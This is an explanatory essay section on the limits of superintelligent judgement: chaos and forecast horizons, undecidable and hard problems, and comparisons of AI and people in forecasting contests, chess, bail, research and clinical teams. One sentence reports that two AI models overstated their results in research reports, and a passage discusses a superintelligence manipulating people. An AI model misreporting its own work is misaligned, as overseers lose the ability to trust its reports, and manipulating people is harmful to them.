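More knowledge, speed and memory can improve a decision only if a better decision is possible. Headroom is the gap between human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. A superintelligence would therefore do no better than a practised child at noughts and crosses, or at guessing today how a fair coin will land next week.

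### Laplace's intelligence and the reply from chaos

In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". If the world works this way, a machine that knows more and calculates faster should be able to predict further ahead, and there should be room to improve on human judgement almost everywhere.

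Heninger and Johnson reply that even if exact knowledge of the present would make the future exactly predictable, approximate knowledge may not make it even approximately predictable. The reason is chaos, the exponential growth of small errors.

A rule that involves no chance can still produce unpredictable results. If you multiply a number between 0 and 1 by ten every day and drop the whole-number part, 0.314159... becomes 0.14159... the next day and 0.4159... the day after. Someone who knows the starting number to six decimal places loses one of them each day, and after six days knows nothing about the current number. Measuring the start ten times more precisely extends the forecast by one day, but extra calculation doesn't extend it at all, because the missing digits aren't in the data.

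In a typical chaotic system, an initial error grows by a factor of e^(λt) after time t, where λ measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance. If that happens at time T, then:

initial error × e^(λT) = tolerance

Dividing by the initial error and taking logarithms gives:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

The tolerance can be set to the typical error of a simple baseline, such as the average temperature for the time of year. T is then the prediction horizon, the time beyond which no forecast beats that baseline.

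Suppose errors double every two days, so λ = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 0.1 degrees and the baseline is typically wrong by 3.2 degrees, the forecast's error matches the baseline's after five doublings, so the horizon is ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000) / 0.35, or about 20 days, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. A further factor of a thousand adds another 20 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need measurements more than 10⁵³ times as precise as the original ones.

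A cleverer forecaster can reduce the initial error by combining measurements better, and can use a more accurate model. Neither changes λ, the rate at which errors grow, because it is a property of the system. Heninger and Johnson add that some of the error can't be removed, because heat and quantum effects make matter slightly uncertain at the smallest scales, and chaos eventually magnifies that uncertainty enough to affect the forecast.

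How soon this happens varies greatly between chaotic systems. The solar system is chaotic, but errors in the planets' positions take roughly five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

In a chaotic system, details also become unpredictable sooner than averages. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in London on 3 July ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. That is enough for a school to decide which month to replace its boiler. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, though it couldn't recover the lost details.

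### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather simulations have become steadily better at forecasting the next few days. Beyond about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, their forecasts are worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

Under the formula, better measurements would keep extending the horizon, though slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts may instead have a fixed limit. Small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A cloud can form and vanish within an hour, while a large storm system lasts for days. An error about small features therefore spreads quickly to features twice the size, then more slowly to the next size up.

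Suppose that an error about features half the size of a storm system takes five days to spoil the forecast of the storm itself, and that each halving of size takes 63% as long as the one before, which is the ratio in the standard theory of turbulence. However small the first error is, the total time can't exceed:

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + ... = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Observing everything down to a thousandth of the storm's size (ten halvings) would allow a forecast of about 13.4 days. Observing everything smaller would add only about three hours. Lorenz's own figure was a little over two weeks. His argument depends on how much energy the atmosphere has in its small features. If they had little enough energy, each halving would add as much time as the one before, and the total would have no limit.

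AI has improved forecasts considerably within this limit. The new models learn from decades of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics, and they produce a forecast in minutes. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast was more accurate than the leading European system on most measures, up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

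It is less clear whether AI could extend the limit. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched what had really happened. The forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. This suggests that much of the error in ordinary forecasts comes from imperfect measurements, but some of the adjustments made up for faults in GraphCast, and the method can't be used for real forecasts because it requires knowing the later weather. However, in 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another AI model of this kind did not reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that causes Lorenz's limit. Such a model could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

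### Chaos in the brain

If brains are chaotic, people may be partly unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson argue that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, because it couldn't always tell how someone would respond to what it said or showed them.

There is good evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons, and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can behave chaotically, though they don't always. The evidence for whole brains is much weaker. Nobody knows whether chaos magnifies atomic-scale uncertainty all the way up to behaviour, or whether a more stable level in between stops it. In a tyre, for instance, the molecules move chaotically but the pressure stays steady. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they present this as an open question.

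Even if Heninger and Johnson are right, a lot of manipulation needs very little prediction. A fraudster who emails a million people, knowing that about one in 10,000 will pay, can expect about a hundred victims without knowing who they will be. A skilled salesperson watches how a customer reacts to each remark before choosing the next. Chaos would protect people best against a long, exact plan for controlling one particular person, which is the case Heninger and Johnson have in mind.

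### Where extra skill stops paying

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman drew a curve in which the skill needed to make the best possible forecast first rises and then falls as the forecast looks further ahead. To guess whether it will rain in the next ten minutes, you can look out of the window. Forecasting the weekend's weather takes satellites, a supercomputer and expert knowledge. For a day three months away, the best available forecast is the seasonal average, which anyone can look up.

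Extra skill is therefore most valuable on questions of moderate difficulty. Philip Tetlock, who ran the long study of political forecasts, similarly advises forecasters to concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither too easy nor impenetrable. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI would have a large advantage in work such as engineering, where people can test a design before relying on it, and a much smaller one in setting strategy for a company or country over many years.

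Barak and Edelman call the curve a cartoon, and there is little evidence for it outside weather forecasting. Their main example is cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, such companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%. But companies may also choose people for their contacts or because others trust them. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are a poor guide to what a far more capable system could do.

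A plan that takes a long time is not necessarily hard to predict. One commenter on the essay gave the example of Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Mathematics doesn't change while people work on it. Another commenter objected that an AI would need only one long-range plan that worked, so showing that most such plans fail would not rule out an AI succeeding.

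### How close are people to the limits?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't show people are close to them. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy, and their signals are slow. It would be a strange coincidence if these biological constraints had stopped human intelligence at exactly the point where more of it would no longer help.

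Sotala also argues that what counts as unpredictable depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Roulette looked like pure chance until 1961, when the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used a small hidden computer to time the ball and wheel and predict roughly where the ball would land. People differ in how far ahead they can predict. In one forecasting tournament, the best forecasters were as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were 100 days ahead.

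A machine could run larger simulations than people can run in their heads. People can usually keep track of about three causes and six steps, according to research by Gary Klein that Sotala cites. Klein describes a professor who forecast Poland's move to a market economy using inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A model that included this reluctance might have done better. A computer model can include thousands of variables, but each one helps only if there is enough evidence about how it behaves.

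The coincidence argument is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that chaos alone rules out superhuman judgement, but it doesn't show how much better than people a machine could judge in any particular field. A machine might forecast elections far better than people do, or only slightly better.

### Plans that need little prediction

A decision can be good even when the forecast is poor. Suppose a farmer knows only that a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. A thirsty crop earns $100,000 in a wet year and $20,000 in a dry one, while a hardy crop earns $70,000 either way. The thirsty crop averages $60,000, so she should plant the hardy one. With a perfect forecast, she could plant the thirsty crop in wet years and the hardy one in dry years, and average $85,000.

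She could also install irrigation. If it made every year as good as a wet one, she could earn $100,000 a year from the thirsty crop, less the cost of the water and equipment. If that cost were below $15,000 a year, she would earn more than she would with a perfect forecast. Greenhouses, railway tracks and fixed-price contracts also make the future easier to predict. But irrigation takes land, money and access to water, so the farmer's gain comes from power as well as judgement.

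Another approach is to correct the plan along the way. Sotala thinks an AI couldn't make one master plan that allows for everything, but points out that a chess expert can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, and wins by responding better as the game goes on. A machine that noticed changes sooner and revised its plans faster could do better than people, even if neither could predict far ahead.

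Chaos can even help an agent that can keep measuring and adjusting, because small pushes can have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA sent its ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel, using small manoeuvres to set up a series of close passes by the Moon. The engineers only had to predict the effect of each push far enough ahead to plan the next.

These possibilities weaken the argument that unpredictability leaves little room to improve on human judgment. Barak and Edelman's curve describes forecasting, and a decision-maker may have a good alternative to a forecast. But people can use the same alternatives, as farmers have done for thousands of years by irrigating their fields.

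### Problems that no computer can solve

Some questions defeat every computer even when all the facts are known exactly. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether other programs will eventually stop or run forever. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose there were such a program, H.
2. Write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers that it would stop, D runs forever. If H answers that it would run forever, D stops.
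3. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

Rice's theorem later extended this to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, infers that a superintelligence could not in general work out what another one will do without simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running it.

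The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a particular one. A program that only prints "hello" will obviously stop. Programmers also prove useful facts about much longer programs, especially ones written to be easy to check.

Other problems are solvable but provably slow to solve. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out who can win from any given chess position grows exponentially as the board gets larger. No future discovery will change that, but the theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which is fixed at 64 squares.

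### Limits that people only suspect

Most well-known claims about hard problems are conjectures. The standard example is 3-SAT. Suppose someone planning a party has a list of wishes, each with three parts, such as "invite Anna, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". A guest list satisfies a wish if it meets at least one part. The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every wish. Checking a single list is easy, but 100 possible guests make 2¹⁰⁰ lists, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

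P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. If P = NP, every problem in NP, including 3-SAT, can be solved by a fast method. Most experts believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They conjectured that for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables (here, possible guests) takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra guests would double that minimum.

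The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For large enough lists, doubling the time takes more and more extra guests. An internal Claude model found another such method, described in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies checked their results in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

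The refutation shows that a widely believed limit can be wrong. People had believed in such limits largely because many able researchers had failed to find faster methods. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier that gives this reason for believing three conjectures, while conceding that it is not mathematical evidence. One conjecture was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers always takes roughly n² steps. An AI-generated proof refuted that conjecture in October too.

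But neither result makes much practical difference. The new method for finding three numbers takes about n^1.9992 steps, which for a million numbers would save about 1% if each step took as long as before. The 3-SAT method gains nothing on real problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the wishes in the party example). The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow adds that the method brings no improvement for some other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

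P versus NP is still open. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, but Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled.

### Why hard problems can have easy answers

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no fast method gives an exact answer to every case of certain problems. We could infer little from it about the quality of a machine's decisions, because a decision-maker usually needs a good answer to one case.

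Suppose three mechanics at a garage have 30 repairs to do, totalling 60 hours of work, and want to finish as early as possible. There are about 200 trillion ways to share out the repairs, and finding the best one is one of the hard problems in NP when the numbers can be as large as you like. A simple rule is to give the next repair to whichever mechanic is free first.

This rule is nearly as good as the best possible plan. The repairs take 60 hours of work in total, so three mechanics need at least 20 hours. Under the rule, all three are busy until the last repair starts, so it starts within 20 hours. If no repair takes more than two hours, everything is done within 22. A machine with unlimited computing power could therefore save at most two hours. The difficulty of finding the perfect plan hardly limits the machine, but the machine also can't do much better than a sensible manager.

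Real cases are also often easier than the worst ones. Programs for problems like 3-SAT regularly solve industrial cases with hundreds of thousands of variables by learning from each dead end which combinations to avoid. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat these programs, and says we are running out of real-world problems that would still require P = NP.

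Good approximations aren't always easy to find. If the party planner tosses a coin to decide whether to invite each guest, a wish about three different guests fails only when all three tosses go the wrong way, so on average seven-eighths of the wishes come true. In 2001, Johan Håstad published a proof that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths in every case, even when some guest list would satisfy all the wishes. A clever planner may still do better on a particular set of wishes.

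Code-breaking is the main exception Fortnow mentions. A nearly correct key is usually useless, and designers try to make keys hard to find in typical cases, not just the worst ones. If they succeed, a superintelligence might be unable to read a message that anyone with the key can read instantly. But the security of most codes in everyday use also rests on unproved conjectures.

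## How machines and people compare on real decisions

Forecasting contests are the most direct test of premise 3 on open-ended events. People and machines predict elections, wars, prices or company launches, and their forecasts are later checked against what happened. By late 2026 the best AI systems had become about as accurate as some of the best human forecasters. In other kinds of decisions, machines' results range from overwhelming wins over people to plain failures.

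### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (o − p)² over all questions. Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

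Even the best possible forecaster rarely scores zero. Suppose candidates in this position win 80% of the time, and nobody has any information that separates the winners from the losers. Answering 80% every time gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Answering 60% gives 0.20. In general, if the event has a chance q:

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's total error combines irreducible error, which nobody with the same information can avoid, and the forecaster's own mistakes. A contest measures only the total, so a score of 0.16 might come from perfect judgement on hard questions or poor judgement on easy ones.

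In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that skilled people are already close to it. In the formula's terms, (p − q)² is already small for a good team, so a superintelligence could reduce it only slightly.

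### Two contests

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test of AI models called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a rough probability. The test compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It uses the median forecast of 39 of them, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

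Several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model analyse their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one measured 41% of the time.

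Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported the scores as of the autumn. They use ForecastBench's scale, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Rough Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
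| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |

All four scores are closer to 50 than to 100, although irreducible error puts 100 out of anyone's reach.

Machines caught up with superforecasters sooner than most people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that an extrapolation from past progress had put parity in November 2026. In a February 2026 survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for AI beating the benchmark, and other experts gave 2030. The survey forecasts may still turn out to be right, because AI has so far only tied with superforecasters.

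Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest in which people and machines answer the same questions in the same months. In spring 2026, 173 bots (programs that forecast without human help) answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the remaining questions, then combined each group's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

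On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 61%, the bots lose by about 20 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score in each contest:

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
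|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 50% instead of 50.13%. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

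In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) attributes much of the machines' strength to speed. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now says that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, the firm's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks AI's judgement is still generally worse than ours, but that human forecasters often rely on judgement because they lack time for a proper analysis. If so, speed can make up for some lack of judgement, as the thought experiment supposes.

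### Is the tie real?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark compares machines that keep improving with people who stopped in 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. In randomised trials, teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

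The superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score that the market's own price would have earned. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.022 on later questions. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap almost entirely, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. The comparison is fair only if markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If traders have since become more accurate, perhaps by using AI, the adjustment understates how well the machines perform relative to the superforecasters.

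The Metaculus contest avoids this problem, since both sides answer the same questions at the same time. This makes it better evidence of a tie, though it covers only events whose outcomes are known within a few months.

Another complaint is that many ForecastBench questions reward looking things up. Checking how often a share price has risen in the past helps to estimate whether it will rise by Friday, and language models are well suited to this. The institute agrees that this may favour AI on dataset questions, and regards market questions as a better test of judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranks above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are also about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. In the spring Metaculus contest, the bots were 3.5 points ahead on the 21 questions with a numerical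 answer and 2.5 points behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions, but both samples are small.

ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price on market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so it might have been doing little more than copying them. Dominus finds that the institute's own test models typically score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market's price on the day forecasts were due. None was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of entries tested.

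But the superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so this objection doesn't invalidate the tie. On market questions, though, the tie is only in how well each improved on a price that other people had already worked out. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could.

The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions with those of the market and of superforecasters, according to Good Judgment. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, and by its own explanations it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s, and the AI's had dipped below 90%. The superforecasters therefore scored better, but only slightly, because a forecast of 92% earns a Brier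 score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect. If there had been no cut, a forecast of 100% would have earned the worst possible score.

The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. Alexander (2026) still relied on the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November.

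### What a tie leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, because no contest has shown AI meaningfully ahead of trained people. Their explanation, that skilled people are already near the irreducible error, is harder to judge. If it is right, machines should catch up with skilled people and then stop improving. But a machine on its way past them would also be close to level with them for a while, and the two 2026 contests are too small to show which is happening. In the spring contest, the 95% interval ran from the bots being 4.9 points behind to 2.4 points ahead. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 1,300 shared questions instead of 99.

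Forecasters still seem to make avoidable errors. The best single bot in the spring contest lost to the professionals by 4.5 points, but combinations of two to ten bots lost by only about 2 points. If the best bot had already made the best possible use of its information, adding forecasts from weaker bots with the same information could not have helped. The same reasoning applies to superforecasters, whose teams do better than their individual members, but we can infer less from it about how much good teams could still improve.

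Forecasts about AI seem to leave plenty of room for improvement. Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was solved in November. A single surprise proves little, but errors in the same direction year after year can be reduced. They also show that people and machines can score the same because they make the same mistake.

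Most contest questions also differ from decisions in that they are only about whether something will happen. To choose an action, a decision-maker needs P(s | a), the probability of an outcome if they take that action. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

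Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a town council asks whether a road will have many accidents next year if the council lowers the speed limit. The answer may be yes, because councils mostly lower limits on dangerous roads. But the council needs to know how many accidents the lower limit would prevent, which is an identification problem like the drug's effect on recovery. To avoid this problem, the institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

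### Chess and bail

In chess, people turned out to be very far from the best possible play. A player rated d points above the opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer lists. With a lead of 700 points, a program would score about 98%, though this figure is rough because people and programs are rated in separate pools of opponents. Handicap games provide more direct evidence. A version of the program Leela has beaten grandmasters at fast chess after starting without one of its knights.

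Chess also gives a machine unlimited practice with perfect feedback. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver and colleagues (2018) trained the program AlphaZero for about nine hours on 44 million games against itself, each with a known result.

Decisions about bail give far less feedback. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program to predict this risk from several years of New York City cases. They estimated that using its predictions to choose whom to jail could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no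 more missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court.

This comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The program might recommend releasing a man whom the judge jailed because he seemed drunk or threatening in court, behavior that isn't in the records.

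The researchers partly solved this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Defendants come before whichever judge is on duty, so the two judges' defendants are alike on average. The program then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. All 90 were actually released, so the records include whether each one came to court. If 14 of the strict judge's 80 missed court but only 11 of the program's remaining 80 did, the program chose better while jailing the same number.

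In the New York data, the program beat the stricter judges in this test. But the test can't show what would happen if the program released people whom even lenient judges jail. The headline estimates assume that these people would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records.

A risk score tested in Wisconsin did worse than the New York program. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in which a judge saw a simple risk score in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Decisions made by the score alone, or by a language model, would have been less accurate than the judge's. The New York program learned from a very large number of local cases, so an advantage over judges may depend on having that much relevant data.

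### Research and freelance work

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well people and AI models decide which experiments to run, a choice researchers often make with little to guide them. On eight open-ended tasks in AI research, either a person or a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding program carried out the experiments for everyone, which separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. The model Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, so 100 hours of experiments for the expert would correspond to about 43 for the model. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

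Models have done much worse at inventing something new. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results provide little evidence about invention.

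Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. The best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects, but any conclusion about this kind of work goes out of date within months.

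Across these cases, machines have done best where they could learn from many examples or attempts with quick, accurate feedback, and where people are slow or inconsistent. Chess is the extreme case. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 mostly fit too, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Machines have done worst where they had to find a new approach and then judge for themselves whether it had worked. Forecasting falls in between, since feedback is accurate but arrives late, and chance affects every result.

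This pattern could change quickly. The models that failed to invent a training method were older than the one that chose experiments well, so some of the difference between the two results may come from the models rather than the tasks.

### People and machines together

If machines and people make different mistakes, a team of both might do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine.

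Teams of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the people were less accurate. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%.

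When a person overrules a machine on a yes-or-no question, she either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. She therefore improves the results only if more than half of the answers she overrules are wrong. Suppose the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100, and she overrules it in 20. If she catches six of its ten mistakes, she also spoils 14 correct answers, and the two together get 82 right. She is better than chance at finding mistakes, since overruling 20 cases at random would catch only two on average, but the machine would do better alone. If the machine were right in 99 cases out of 100, she could improve the results only by overruling its one mistake and none of its correct answers.

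These experiments mostly used older AI systems, and about nine-tenths of the results came from tasks where people chose between options. Teams did better on average in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, but there were too few of these results to be confident.

Doctors in a 2024 trial also gained almost nothing from access to a language model that outscored them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone, with instructions carefully written by the researchers, scored 92%. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's job, though, such as finding out which facts matter.

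Later trials in real clinics went better, perhaps because they gave the machine a more specific role. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. A language model checked the clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted only when it found a possible error. Clinicians with this help made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

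Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. For half the women, an AI system first rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test the AI on its own, so it shows that the AI helped radiologists, but not whether they did better with it than it would have done alone.

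Chess has the longest history of teams of people and computers. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a program. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines mattered more than being a strong player. At the time, programs were excellent at calculation but misjudged some long-term plans, so a person could still correct them.

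As chess programs improved, people found less to correct. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in a draw, so there is little sign that one person's contribution is better than another's. Overruling a modern program in an ordinary game would usually make its play worse.

But a chess program has the whole position as input, so its human partner has no extra facts to give it. Doctors and judges often know facts about a case that the machine lacks, so they may have something to add long after it has become better at reasoning, provided they pass on what they know and don't simply overrule it.

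## Whether better decisions bring control over events

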